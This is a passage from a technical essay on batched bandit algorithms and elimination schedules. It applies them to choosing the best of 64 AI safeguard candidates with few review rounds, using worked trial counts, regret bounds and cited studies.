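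1. Put all K candidates on the list of survivors.
2. In each round m from 1 to M − 1, test all survivors equally often until the total number of trials reaches t_m.
3. Compute each survivor's average over all its trials so far, including those from earlier rounds. Call the number of trials behind each average τ.
4. Remove every survivor whose average trails the highest one by at least √(γ·log(TK)/τ).
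5. In round M, use the survivor with the highest average for everything that remains.

Step 4 removes only candidates that trail the leader, so at least one always remains. It may remove none, since the rule doesn't require a set number of removals. The margin is proportional to 1/√τ, so early rounds remove only candidates that are far behind. If the trials don't divide evenly among the survivors, Gao and colleagues leave the extra ones out of the averages.

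The schedule fixes the total number of trials in each round, so the trials per survivor grow as the list gets shorter. With 6,400 trials per round, each of the 64 candidates gets 100 in round one and, if nine survive, each gets 711 in round two. Fixing the trials per survivor instead would save trials but leave booked reviewers idle. Fixed totals also let many copies of BaSE run side by side with all their rounds ending together, a property that Esfandiari, Mirrokni and Schneider (2022) rely on in *Anonymous Bandits for Multi-User Systems*. A developer choosing safeguards for several models could use this to share one review team across them.

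### Why the best candidate survives

The proof needs only the Hoeffding bound for two averages. Let the team fix in advance how many trials each survivor will have had at the end of each round, and call this number n. At the end of a round, the team drops the best candidate only if some rival's average is ahead by the margin w or more. The rival's true block rate is no higher than that of the best, so the observed difference must exceed the true difference by at least w. The probability of this is at most exp(−n·w²). There are K − 1 rivals and, with M rounds of testing, M occasions on which it could happen. Adding up the probabilities gives

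P(the team ever drops the best candidate) ≤ M·(K − 1)·exp(−n·w²).

(Rivals that have already left can do no more damage, so counting them in every round only makes the bound more cautious.) Setting the right-hand side to δ/2 gives the margin

w = √(ln(2M(K − 1)/δ) / n).

The other half of δ covers the opposite error, keeping an inferior candidate too long. A candidate whose gap is at least 2w stays only if its observed distance from the best falls short of the true gap by more than w. By the same bound, the probability of this is at most exp(−n·w²). So a candidate with gap Δ should be eliminated once w falls to Δ/2.

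Gao and colleagues use a much wider margin. They assume normally distributed rewards with variance 1 and require γ ≥ 12, which makes the probability that a given rival eliminates the best candidate at a given moment at most 1/(TK)³. Scores between 0 and 1 vary less, so γ = 3 gives the same bound for them. With 64 candidates and T = 228,672, γ = 3 still requires more than five times as many trials as the margin above does at δ = 5% and three rounds, but it lowers the probability of dropping the best candidate to below one in 14 million. A regret guarantee needs a probability this small because a mistake may cause a loss in every remaining use, but a laboratory team that has accepted a 5% risk does not. In simulations with three candidates, Gao and colleagues set γ = 1, below their own requirement, and BaSE came close to the regret of a method with no limit on rounds once it had about four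 rounds.

### An example with 64 candidates

Suppose that one of the team's 64 candidates is the best, one trails it by 0.1, seven trail by 0.2 and 55 trail by 0.4. The team allows an error probability of 5% and at most three rounds of testing. Then

ln(2 × 3 × 63 / 0.05) = ln 7,560 ≈ 8.93, so w = √(8.93/n).

A candidate with gap Δ should be gone when w = Δ/2, which happens at n = 4 × 8.93/Δ². Rounding up from the unrounded logarithm gives the trials per candidate:

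| Gap to the best | Candidates with this gap | Trials needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 55 | 224 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 894 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3,573 |

With a single round, all 64 candidates get 3,573 trials. With two rounds, the team can check the results after 224 trials each, drop the 55 weakest candidates, and run the other nine to 3,573. With three rounds, it checks again at 894 trials and drops seven more, so only two go on to 3,573.

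| Rounds | Round one | Round two | Round three | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 × 3,573 = 228,672 | – | – | 228,672 |
| 2 | 64 × 224 = 14,336 | 9 × (3,573 − 224) = 30,141 | – | 44,477 |
| 3 | 64 × 224 = 14,336 | 9 × (894 − 224) = 6,030 | 2 × (3,573 − 894) = 5,358 | 25,724 |

Adding a second round saves 184,195 trials, and adding a third saves another 18,753, about a tenth as many. A fourth saves nothing. With three rounds, 55 candidates get 224 trials each, 7 get 894 and 2 get 3,573, so each elimination already happens as early as the bound can guarantee it.

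The timing of the team's looks also affects the total number of trials. If the team has two rounds and takes the first look at 894 trials instead of 224, the total is 62,574. Three equal steps of 1,191 trials per survivor take 80,988, more than three times the best three-round total, because the 55 weak candidates get 1,191 trials each when 224 would be enough.

The totals are maximums, and a lucky run can finish below them. After 894 trials, the margin almost exactly equals the runner-up's gap of 0.1, so the runner-up has about an even chance of being eliminated in round two. If that happens, the team finishes after at most 20,366 trials and skips the last three-week wait.

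### What the example assumes

The trials are independent, as in the standard model. All three schedules use the same margin, although a team that looks only once could use a slightly narrower margin and finish in 200,512 trials instead of 228,672. The biggest assumption is that the team knows the gap levels when it sets the schedule, so it knows that the right times to look are 224, 894 and 3,573, even though it doesn't know which candidate is at which level.

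A team that really knew this could do far better. The earlier calculation for 64 candidates and a smallest gap of 0.10 came to 45,696 trials in one round, a fifth of the figure here. There the team simply picked the highest average. Here it needs a margin of half the gap, which quadruples the trials. (The rest of the difference comes from allowing for three looks and two kinds of error.)

The same shortcut works in rounds. Much as in Even-Dar and colleagues' artificial case, the team could keep the top nine safeguards after 45 trials each, the top two after 179 each in total, and the winner after 714. That takes 5,156 trials, still about a ninth as many as one round would take.

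BaSE's margin is worth the extra evaluation because real teams misjudge the gaps between candidates. If the runner-up trails by only 0.05, a team that always keeps the top two and then the top one will name a winner without knowing that the two were close. Under the elimination rule, both candidates remain about half the time after 3,573 trials, in which case the team can see that it hasn't yet determined which is better. A wrong guess about the gaps means more trials or rounds under this rule, but the bound on the chance of eliminating the best candidate holds whatever the gaps are.

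Near-ties take many trials to separate, so Even-Dar and colleagues suggest stopping early when any candidate within a tolerance ε of the best will do. With the margin used here, the team can stop and take the leader as soon as w is no larger than ε. The leader's shortfall is then at most ε, except with the small probability already allowed for. The 64-candidate test ends after round two with a tolerance of 0.1, but a tolerance of 0.02 requires about 22,300 trials of each remaining candidate.

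### Schedules for unknown gaps

When the team can't guess the gap levels, the usual choice is a geometric schedule, in which the number of trials grows by a constant factor each round. In *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2019) give each surviving safeguard about q trials in round one, q² in round two, q³ in round three and so on. Gao and colleagues instead let the total number of trials grow by a constant factor each round.

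Multiplying the total trials per candidate by a constant factor q each round limits waste at every gap size. Suppose a candidate needs n trials before the rule is sure to remove it. If a round ends just short of n, the candidate stays for one more round and leaves with about q·n trials. Not knowing its gap therefore multiplies the trials it needs by at most about q, whether n is 200 or 20,000. Equal rounds don't limit waste in this way, because the first may already be many times too long for the weakest candidates.

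Multiplying the number of trials by four each round is convenient because it halves the margin. *Does Feedback Help in Bandits with Arm Erasures?* (2025) describes a version with 4, 16, 64, ... trials per survivor, in which each decision uses only the newest round's results. The newest round is about three times as large as all earlier rounds combined, so this discards only about a quarter of the data.

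For the 64 candidates, the team might start with 200 trials each and quadruple the cumulative number every round. Checking the results four times instead of three raises the 8.93 in the margin formula to 9.22.

| Trials per survivor so far | Margin w | Smallest gap sure to be gone (2w) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.215 | 0.429 |
| 800 | 0.107 | 0.215 |
| 3,200 | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| 12,800 | 0.027 | 0.054 |

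This schedule is unlucky for the example, since each gap level (0.4, 0.2 and 0.1) just misses the guarantee in the round meant for it. If every group stayed one round longer, the total would be 64 × 800 + 9 × 2,400 + 2 × 9,600 = 92,000 trials, about 3.6 times the 25,724 of the schedule built on known gaps. But the Hoeffding bound is so cautious that, by the normal approximation, there is an over 99% chance that all three groups will be eliminated in the rounds meant for them. The test would then end after three rounds and at most 64 × 200 + 9 × 600 + 2 × 2,400 = 23,000 trials. So a team that starts with a sensible first round loses very little by not knowing the gaps.

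Choosing the size of the first round takes judgment, and the published formulas are poor guides. Esfandiari and colleagues set q = T^(1/M). With T = 228,672 and four rounds, the last reserved for use, q is about 22, and round one gives each candidate 21 trials. Their margin at that point is 1.33, and scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by that much, so the team waits three weeks for a round that removes no candidates. Taken literally, Gao and colleagues' formula gives only about 22 trials in the whole first round, fewer than one per candidate. These schedules are designed for regret bounds in which constant factors don't matter. A team with few rounds should make the first one large enough to remove the candidates it expects to be bad.

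A smaller growth factor can save trials but require more rounds. Doubling instead of quadrupling would cut the possible waste per candidate to a factor of about two, but going from 200 to 12,800 trials would then take up to seven rounds instead of four.

How much elimination saves also depends on how the candidates are spread. In the example, 55 of the 64 are hopeless, which may be too optimistic for a list that includes a dozen rewordings of the same prompt. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing*, study candidates whose quality is spread fairly evenly, and find that the number of survivors then shrinks roughly in proportion to the margin. Quadrupling the trials per candidate then removes only about half the list, so each round uses about twice as many trials as the one before. If the 64 block rates were evenly spaced from the best down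 to 0.4 below it, the quadrupling schedule would use about 12,800, 20,400, 40,800 and 86,400 trials in its four rounds and still leave about five candidates. Testing all 64 equally to the same depth would take 819,200 trials, so elimination still saves four-fifths of them, but most of the trials it does use go to telling good safeguards from slightly better ones.

Sometimes the team can't choose when its rounds end. For example, reviewers may return scores in irregular lots, as quality checks allow. In *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, Qiao and Wu (2026) extend BaSE to schedules that someone else sets. They measure a schedule's difficulty by the largest ratio of a round's size to the total number of trials before it. A large ratio means that the learner commits to many trials on little evidence. Geometric growth keeps this ratio constant, which helps explain why it works.

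Qiao and Wu's algorithm differs from BaSE in one step. When a batch of results arrives, the learner eliminates candidates only if it has run at least twice as many trials since the last elimination as in the stretch before that elimination. Otherwise, it merges the batch with the next one. They prove that merging raises their measure of difficulty by at most a constant factor, so a team loses little by waiting for more scores before acting on a small batch.

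### A field test

The largest live test of a method from this family evaluated news and video cards rather than safeguards. Jia and colleagues worked with Glance, a company that shows these cards on phone lock screens. Its staff produce around 200 cards an hour, and about 70% of them are obsolete within 48 hours, so Glance has to find out quickly which new cards people like.

Over the first 14 days of July 2021, the new method chose cards for 514,111 users, who saw them about 18 million times. The control group kept the company's existing recommender, a neural network that predicted each user's interest in each card. Jia and colleagues compared the change in each group since May, to allow for a general fall in use after the peak of the Covid-19 pandemic. The new method raised viewing time per user per day by 4.32% and click-throughs by 7.48%, even though it didn't tailor its choices to individual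 users.

The gains are probably real, but less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The analysis treats data from the same user on different days as independent. The bootstrap check (repeated random resampling of the data) doesn't correct for this, because it draws single observations instead of whole users.

The trial is also weak evidence for elimination over several rounds. The version tested had only one exploration phase, which took about 20% of views, and then used what it had learned. It started from the neural network's predictions and updated them every hour. The old recommender didn't use clicks on a card to correct its forecast for that card, so much of the gain may come from using such feedback at all. An hourly update is also much faster than a three-week review.

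Jia and colleagues' offline simulations on Glance's data are closer to the safeguard problem because some of them had too few users for the number of cards, much as a red-team exercise has too few testers for 64 candidates. In those simulations, versions with three or four levels of elimination did substantially better than versions with one or two.

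## How many rounds keep regret low

Glance updated its card choices every hour, so it didn't need to limit its number of rounds. A developer that compares safeguards on live traffic and waits weeks for reviewed scores does need to, because regret keeps growing until the next review. Here T is the number of attacks the candidates face. At the earlier rate of 100 attacks per million conversations, 10,000 attacks take 100 million conversations to accumulate. M includes the final round of pure use, so three rounds allow two reviews.

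### Worst-case and gap-dependent regret

A method's regret depends on the gaps, which nobody knows in advance. *Worst-case regret* (minimax regret) is the method's highest expected regret over all possible sets of block rates. *Gap-dependent regret* is a function of the actual gaps, so it is low when the candidates differ a lot.

A learner that sees each result immediately needs on the order of 1/Δ² trials to tell two candidates apart, where Δ is the gap between their success rates. Each trial of the worse candidate adds Δ to the regret, so learning which is better adds about 1/Δ. If the gap is tiny, the learner may never find out which candidate is better, but using the worse one against all T attacks adds only T × Δ. These two amounts are equal at Δ = 1/√T, where both are √T. With 10,000 attacks, regret is therefore largest when the gap is about 0.01, and it is then about 100. For K candidates,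 the worst case grows to √(KT).

Perchet and colleagues worked out what happens when two candidates share M rounds on a fixed schedule. Gao and colleagues extended the results to K candidates:

worst-case regret ≈ √K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

gap-dependent regret ≈ K × T^(1/M) / Δ

Here Δ is the smallest gap, and ≈ leaves out constants and powers of logarithms. Both papers prove that no method with a fixed schedule can do better, apart from the omitted factors. The table gives the part that depends on T and M, with T = 10,000.

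| Rounds M | Reviews | T-factor, worst case | T-factor, gap-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 464 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 193 | 22 |
| 4 | 3 | 136 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 116 | 6.3 |
| Fully sequential | after every trial | 100 | 1 |

With ten thousand attacks, the first review cuts the worst-case factor by over 95%, while the fourth lowers it by only about 20. For T attacks and M rounds, the factor is √T multiplied by T^(1/(2(2^M − 1))), and each extra round more than halves that exponent. Once 2^M is about log₂ T, the factor is only about √2 times √T. A team therefore needs about log₂ log₂ T rounds, which is 3.7 for ten thousand attacks and 5.3 for a trillion.

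The gap-dependent factor, T^(1/M), falls more slowly. It drops to about 2.7 when M = ln T, which is 9 rounds for ten thousand attacks and 28 for a trillion. Gao and colleagues show that these counts are close to necessary. Matching the fully sequential learner's worst-case regret takes on the order of log log T rounds, and matching its gap-dependent guarantee takes at least log T / log log T rounds.

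The factors in the table omit constants and logarithms, so a factor of 193 is not the expected number of extra successful attacks. The omitted terms can be larger than the differences between rows, and with 10,000 attacks they can reverse the ranking of two schedules.

### Building the worst-case schedule

The worst-case schedule is set so that the maximum regret is about the same in every round. Let t₁, t₂, … be the total number of trials at the end of each round. The team knows nothing in round one, so its regret can be as high as t₁. Later rounds test only the candidates that survive elimination. A candidate that survives the review at t₁ has had at least t₁/K trials, and the rule would probably have removed it if it were much more than √(K/t₁) behind the leader. Regret is therefore at most about t₂ × √(K/t₁) in round two and, by the same reasoning, t₃ × √(K/t₂) in round three.

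Leave K aside and call the common cost a. Then t₁ = a and every later review comes at

t_m = a × √t_(m−1).

For three rounds, t₁ = a, t₂ = a^(3/2) and t₃ = a^(7/4). The last round has to end at T, so a = T^(4/7), which is 193 for 10,000 attacks. The reviews come after 193 and 193 × √193 ≈ 2,681 attacks, and the last round runs to 10,000. With M rounds, the final exponent of a is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 − 2^(1−M), which is where the formula comes from.

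The only step left in the proof of the upper bound is to show that the elimination rule seldom errs. The wide margin that Gao and colleagues use keeps the probability of an error on the order of 1/T, so even an error that causes the maximum regret of T adds only a constant to the expected regret. Summing the regret over M rounds gives M × a × √K, with a logarithmic factor from the margin.

For the gap-dependent guarantee, the team should use a geometric schedule, in which each review comes after T^(1/M) times as many attacks as the previous one. An inferior candidate then gets at most about T^(1/M) times the trials it needs, so it adds at most about T^(1/M)/Δ to the regret instead of 1/Δ, and K such candidates add K times as much. With 10,000 attacks and three rounds, the reviews come after 22 and 464 attacks, much earlier than in the worst-case schedule.

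With 64 candidates, 10,000 attacks are too few for either schedule, since a review after 193 attacks gives each candidate only three trials. With a million attacks, the worst-case schedule puts the reviews after about 2,700 and 139,000 attacks, so each candidate gets 42 trials in round one. Still ignoring constants, the bound is then 8 × 2,683 ≈ 21,000 extra successful attacks, or about 2% of all attacks, compared with 8,000 for a fully sequential learner.

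### Why every fixed schedule has a bad gap

Perchet and colleagues show that a cleverer schedule can't do better by considering two mirror-image cases. Candidate A is better by Δ in one case, and candidate B is better by the same amount in the other. After t trials with normally distributed results of variance 1, any method picks the wrong candidate with probability at least ¼ × exp(−tΔ²/2) in one of the two cases. If Δ = 1/√t, this lower bound is about 15%.

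Anyone who knows the schedule can use this to find a gap that makes its regret high. If the gap is 1/√t₁, the team still can't reliably tell at the first review which candidate is better, so it risks using the wrong one until t₂, which adds regret of order t₂/√t₁. With a gap of 1/√t₂, the same problem arises in the last round and adds regret of about T/√t₂. With a gap close to 1, the first round adds regret of about t₁. The next table compares these three amounts for different schedules, with T = 10,000.

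| Schedule | Reviews after | Cost t₁ | Cost t₂/√t₁ | Cost T/√t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 193; 2,681 | 193 | 193 | 193 |
| Geometric | 22; 464 | 22 | 100 | 464 |
| Equal rounds | 3,333; 6,667 | 3,333 | 115 | 122 |

The three regret terms can't all be below 193. If each is at most a, then t₁ ≤ a, t₂ ≤ a^(3/2) and T ≤ a^(7/4), so a is at least T^(4/7) ≈ 193. Moving a review earlier or later lowers the regret in one gap between reviews but raises it in another.

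The same argument gives the gap-dependent bound. Multiplying each of the three regrets by its gap gives t₁, t₂/t₁ and T/t₂. Their product is T for any schedule, so the largest is at least T^(1/3), and the geometric schedule makes all three equal.

For K candidates, Gao and colleagues compare many cases instead of two. After t trials, some candidate has had no more than about t/K of them. That candidate could beat all the others by about √(K/t) without the team noticing, which explains the extra √K.

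Equal rounds do badly in the table because the team runs a third of all attacks before it looks at any results. Clinical trials have traditionally used rounds of equal size. Perchet and colleagues show that equal rounds are optimal if the goal is to minimize the largest excess regret beyond what would be unavoidable if the gap were known. But even the smallest achievable excess is of order T/M, which for a small M is a fixed share of all attacks.

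### What the constants do to a small comparison

The formulas favour the worst-case schedule over the geometric one by 193 to 464. A direct calculation for two candidates gives a different picture. Let their block rates lie symmetrically around 50%, and let the team use the elimination margin from the example with 64 candidates, recalculated for two candidates and δ = 5%. At the second review it commits to the leader. By the normal approximation (and an exact calculation for the first geometric review, which has only 11 trials per candidate), the expected regret over 10,000 attacks is:

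| Gap | Worst-case schedule | Geometric schedule | Equal rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 48 | 98 | 833 |
| 0.20 | 176 | 46 | 333 |
| 0.10 | 129 | 38 | 167 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 79 | 132 |
| 0.02 | 49 | 68 | 69 |

Over all gaps, the worst-case schedule loses at most about 180 and the geometric schedule at most about 100, so the geometric schedule does better even in the worst case, which the other schedule is designed for. The figure of 464 is too high because it assumes that a team with an undetectable gap always picks the worse candidate. The team would pick the better one more than half the time, and more often as the gap grows, so the loss from wrong commitments falls to about 80. The worst-case schedule also keeps the team testing both candidates equally until 2,681, although a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 would usually be detectable after a few hundred trials. By the same rough calculation, the worst-case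 schedule would do better only at tens of millions of attacks.

In published simulations by Gao and colleagues, with three candidates and T = 50,000, the worst-case schedule typically had the lowest regret of the three schedules. But the simulated results had a variance of 1, at least four times that of a blocked-or-not score, and later reviews work better when results are noisier. The best candidate was also always 0.1 ahead. A team with a few thousand attacks should run simulations with its own margin and plausible gaps before it adopts either formula.

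The simulations are better evidence for the number of rounds. BaSE needed about four rounds to come close to a fully sequential learner, which agrees with log₂ log₂ 50,000 = 3.96. Perchet and colleagues compared five rounds with UCB2, an older method that needs roughly 50 rounds in their setting. With normally distributed results and T between 10,000 and 40,000, five rounds on the worst-case schedule gave lower regret than UCB2. UCB2 usually did better in their other comparisons, but it takes much longer. For a medical study that measures outcomes after six months, they estimate that their method would take 1.5 years and UCB2 as many as 28 years.

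### Choosing round sizes from the results

The lower-bound argument works only if the schedule is known before the bad gap is chosen. It might not apply to a team that adapts its schedule, ending the next round early when the candidates look far apart and late when they look close. Gao and colleagues note that drawing the review dates at random is enough to make the argument fail.

They therefore take the team's method as given and construct the difficult cases afterwards. Suppose a timeline has marks at 0, 193, 2,681 and 10,000. Whatever dates a team with three rounds chooses, at least one round must cover the whole stretch between two neighbouring marks. For example, if round one ends before 193 and round two ends before 2,681, round three has to cover everything from 2,681 to 10,000. For each stretch, there is a gap too small to detect beforehand but large enough to add substantial regret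 during it. Because the team can't detect the gap, it runs a round covering that stretch about as often when the gap exists as when it doesn't.

There are M possible jumps, so the proof can guarantee only that one of them has a probability of order 1/M. The bound loses a second factor of M because the gaps must be smaller to keep all M cases hard to distinguish. The lower bounds for adaptive schedules are therefore the fixed-schedule bounds divided by M². With three rounds, adaptive schedules could in principle be up to nine times better than fixed ones.

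A developer that has to book reviewers months ahead gives up little in the worst case by fixing its review dates. With two rounds, the team's only free choice is the size of round one, which it has to make before it has any results, so it has nothing to adapt. With three rounds, it can use results to set only the date of the second review. No batched method can beat a fully sequential one, so the factor for worst-case regret can fall from 193 to 100 at best. The gap-dependent factor could fall further, from 22 to 2.4.

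Gao and colleagues listed removing the M² as an open problem, and it appears to still be open. In *Batched Kernelized Bandits*, Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026) study very large sets of options whose scores vary smoothly, as block rates might when a team tunes a classifier's threshold. They also find that adaptive rounds are essentially no better than fixed ones in the worst case, but their lower bound is still weakened by a factor that is a power of the number of rounds. The lower bound in *Memory–Batch Tradeoffs in Lipschitz Bandits* (2026) is weakened too, by a factor of exactly M². The question matters little in practice, because worst-case guarantees need so few rounds that M² stays small.

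*The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) studies problems in which the best choice depends on the user or the request. It finds that a learner who doesn't know how hard the problem is needs on the order of log log T rounds to avoid extra regret from not knowing, and that this many rounds are enough. The proof again constructs several levels of difficulty and shows that any choice of review dates, fixed or adaptive, works badly for at least one of them.

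### When most candidates are far behind

The gap-dependent formula charges all K candidates as if each were as close to the best as the runner-up. In the earlier example with 64 candidates, one trails by 0.1, seven by 0.2 and 55 by 0.4. K/Δ is then 640, but the sum of 1/Δ over the 63 inferior candidates is only 182.5. Esfandiari and colleagues proved a bound that uses this sum:

expected regret ≤ 9 × T^(1/M) × ln(2KTM) × (sum of 1/Δ).

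They achieve this by fixing the number of trials per surviving candidate instead of the total per round. The size of each round then depends on how many candidates have dropped out, so the schedule is adaptive.

The bound has explicit constants, so a team can check whether it is informative. For two candidates with a gap of 0.1, 10,000 attacks and three rounds, it limits regret to about 22,700, but using the worse candidate every time would give a regret of only 1,000. No number of rounds brings the bound below 1,000 with 10,000 attacks, and with three rounds it becomes informative only at about 1.9 million attacks. The geometric schedule's regret was about 38 in the calculation above, so the bound describes how regret grows but is not useful for budgeting.

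Qiao and Wu show how fixing the total number of trials in each round can increase regret. Suppose two of N candidates are nearly tied for first place and the rest are far behind. The three rounds contain N, N² and N³ trials, which is almost exactly the geometric schedule. Round one gives each candidate about one trial, too few to find the leading pair, so the team has to spread round two over all N candidates. The pair then gets on the order of N trials, too few to tell which is better, so the team has to guess which one to use for all N³ trials in round three. The regret is of order N^(5/2), while the method of Esfandiari and colleagues has a bound of order N², apart from logarithms.

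Adaptive sizes therefore gain a factor of about √N, rather than just a power of M. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because their comparison measures difficulty by the smallest gap alone. For 64 candidates, √N is only eight, and constants and logarithms could easily cancel that gain. A fixed schedule with a larger first round would also avoid this problem.

If someone else sets the review dates, Qiao and Wu's bound on worst-case regret is about √(αKT), where α is the largest ratio of a round's size to the number of trials before it. A team loses only logarithmic factors if no round is larger than the number of trials before it. For the version with the sum of 1/Δ, Qiao and Wu prove an upper bound proportional to α² and, for their hidden pair, a lower bound proportional to α^(3/2). No one has yet proved matching bounds.

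### Few rounds require a full record

All these results assume that the team remembers every candidate's scores between rounds. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that can carry only W bits of information forward. A learner that reacts after every trial can come close to the lowest possible worst-case regret with memory of order log T bits, enough for a few numbers. With unlimited memory, a learner can come that close in about log log T rounds. A learner limited to W bits needs at least on the order of K/W rounds, even if it chooses the size of each round based on earlier results.

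The proof uses cases in which half of the K candidates block 50% of attacks and the others block none. A learner with low regret can't test the useless half much, but it has to test every good candidate, because any of them might be slightly better than the rest. Its pattern of testing therefore reveals which half is good, and specifying that half takes on the order of K bits. At most W bits pass from each round to the next, so the number of rounds times W must be at least on the order of K.

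Huang and colleagues also give a method that nearly reaches this limit. It stores one champion and a short summary of its performance, compares the champion with a small block of challengers, then moves to the next block. Halving the memory roughly doubles the number of rounds.

The limit doesn't matter to a team with a spreadsheet, because storing the numbers of trials and blocked attacks for 64 candidates takes only 224 bytes, with each number up to 10,000. Even if the theorem's unspecified constants were all 1, it would apply to 64 candidates only when T, the number of trials, exceeded roughly 500 trillion. But a team's own procedures can create the same bottleneck. If a contractor reports only the winner of each round and discards the other scores, the team has to use something like the champion-and-challengers method, which takes at least eight rounds for 64 candidates in blocks of eight.

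## How many rounds identify the best candidate with set confidence

A laboratory team wants to name the best safeguard with an error probability of at most δ, using few trials and few rounds. It doesn't need to keep regret low. Theorists have proved three answers to how many rounds this takes: at most five, a number that grows like log(1/Δ), and three. The answers differ because they make different assumptions about what the team knows beforehand, how small δ is and how many trials the team may use. All M rounds are for testing, since there is no final round in which the team uses the chosen safeguard.

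### When the team knows how small the gap can be

Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, assume that the team knows a number Δ and can be sure that the smallest gap is no smaller. Their method then finds the best of K candidates in M rounds with a number of trials of the order of

(K/Δ²) × (ilog^(M)(K) + log(1/δ)).

The iterated logarithm ilog^(M)(K) is the result of starting with K and taking the logarithm M times, replacing any value below 1 with 1. With base-2 logarithms, 64 becomes 6, then 2.6, then 1.4, then 1. The number of logarithms it takes to bring K down to 1 or less is called log* K ("log star"). It is 4 for 64 and 5 for every number from 65,537 to 2^65,536, which has almost 20,000 digits. After log* K rounds, the number of trials is of the lowest possible order, so five rounds are enough for any realistic list. Earlier methods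 that matched this order needed about log₂ K rounds, or six for 64 candidates.

Adding a second round reduces the total number of trials because the first round can tolerate mistakes. Suppose one candidate is better than all the others by exactly Δ. Testing whether a candidate is the best one, with error probability p, takes about log(1/p)/Δ² trials. A team with one round has to judge all K candidates correctly, so p must be about 1/K and each candidate needs about (log K)/Δ² trials. With two rounds, the team can set p to about 1/log K in the first. The best candidate will probably stay near the top, and only about one in log K of the others will look as good by luck. That leaves few enough candidates for the team to give each one the full (log K)/Δ² trials in the second round.

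With 2^20 candidates (about a million), round one then uses 4.3 units per candidate, and round two uses 20 units for each of the about 52,000 remaining candidates. The two rounds use 5.6 million units in total, while a single round would use 21 million.

Agarwal and colleagues call the general version aggressive elimination. With m candidates and M rounds left, it works as follows:

1. Run (2/Δ²) × (ilog^(M)(m) + log(8/δ)) trials of each candidate.
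2. If this is the last round, name the candidate with the highest average.
3. Otherwise keep the 1 + m/ilog^(M−1)(m) candidates with the highest averages, and repeat with one round fewer and half the δ.

This method drops a set number of candidates at each cut, whereas BaSE drops any candidate that trails by a set margin. Each cut leaves more trials for the remaining candidates, so their averages become more accurate and the next cut can remove a larger share of them. The table gives the value of the bracketed term in the formula for δ = 5%, using base-2 logarithms and omitting constants.

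| Rounds M | Bracket, 64 candidates | Bracket, 2^20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 24.3 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

Each figure includes 4.3 from log(1/δ), the term set by the required confidence, which extra rounds can't reduce. For 64 candidates, adding a second round appears to save one third of the trials, and adding a fourth round appears to save only about 6%.

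Even these savings are optimistic for a list this short. The proof covers only M up to log* K − 3, which means one round for 64 candidates and two rounds once there are more than 65,536. By Hoeffding's bound, if all 63 rivals trail the best candidate by 0.1 and δ = 5%, one round takes 714 trials per candidate, or 45,696 in all. With two rounds, the team can run 517 trials of each candidate, keep the top eight, and run 725 new trials of each. After the first round, the expected number of rivals ahead of the best is at most 0.36, so the chance that eight or more are ahead is at most 4.5%. The second round adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the chance of error. The two rounds take 38,888 trials in total, only 15% fewer than one round.

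Agarwal and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. Their hard case is again one better candidate among equals. If the first round gives each candidate s/Δ² trials, it can narrow the search only to about K/2^(c·s) candidates, where c is a constant. A team that runs few trials in the first round therefore faces nearly the same problem in the second, with a list that is still long. Repeating the argument gives a lower bound of the order of (K/Δ²) × ilog^(M)(K)/M⁴. Dividing by M⁴ makes the bound weak for any particular small M, but it still shows that the required number of rounds grows with K, though slowly.

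The same pattern appears when each test changes several parts of a system at once. *Feedback Rounds and Query Costs in Sparse Product Pure Exploration* (Peng and Yang, 2026) studies a product with many components, each with several possible settings. A trial returns one noisy sum of the effects of the settings it changes. Each additional round again removes one logarithm from the number of trials needed, until that number reaches a minimum set by the required confidence. In 1,200 simulated problems with the same trial budget, two rounds found a good enough combination in 779 and four rounds in 1,070. A developer combining filters, prompts and classifiers faces a similar problem, but safeguards overlap, so their effects don't sum as the model assumes.

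A team that uses aggressive elimination has to supply Δ itself. If it sets Δ to 0.05 when the true gap is 0.1, it runs four times as many trials as it needed. If it sets Δ to 0.1 when the true gap is 0.05, the guarantee fails and the data don't reveal it. The team can avoid this problem by accepting any candidate within a tolerance ε of the best, because it can choose ε without knowing the gaps. Agarwal and colleagues note that their method extends easily to this goal.

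The larger drawback is that the factor K/Δ² uses the smallest gap for every candidate, even those far behind the best. In the earlier example with 64 candidates (one 0.1 behind the best, seven 0.2 behind and the other 55 behind by 0.4), K/Δ² is 6,400. Summing 1/Δ² over the 63 inferior candidates, with each one's own gap as Δ, gives only 619.

### When the gaps are unknown

A team that doesn't know the gaps can come close to that sum by using the quadrupling schedule, which halves the detectable gap in each round. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) gives an explicit count for a method of this kind. With high probability, the method eliminates the runner-up by round log₂(4/Δ), rounded up, where Δ is the gap between the runner-up and the best candidate. That is six rounds for a gap of 0.1, seven for 0.05 and nine for 0.01.

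A sensible team would skip the first few of these rounds, which can detect only very large gaps. It can also skip the last rounds if it accepts any candidate within a tolerance ε of the best. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (2026) describes a version of elimination that ends after about log₂(σ/ε) rounds, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. Every remaining candidate is then within ε of the best. Blocked-or-not scores have a σ of at most 0.5, so a tolerance of 0.02 allows about five rounds. The 64-candidate team's quadrupling schedule gives a similar answer, since its margin falls below 0.02 in round five.

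Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the number of rounds really has to depend on the gaps. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, proved that it does. They study several learners who test in parallel and share results at intervals, but the result carries over to a single team that tests in rounds. If a method keeps its trials within logarithmic factors of the sum of 1/Δ², there are cases in which it needs at least on the order of

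log(1/Δ) / log log(1/Δ)

rounds.

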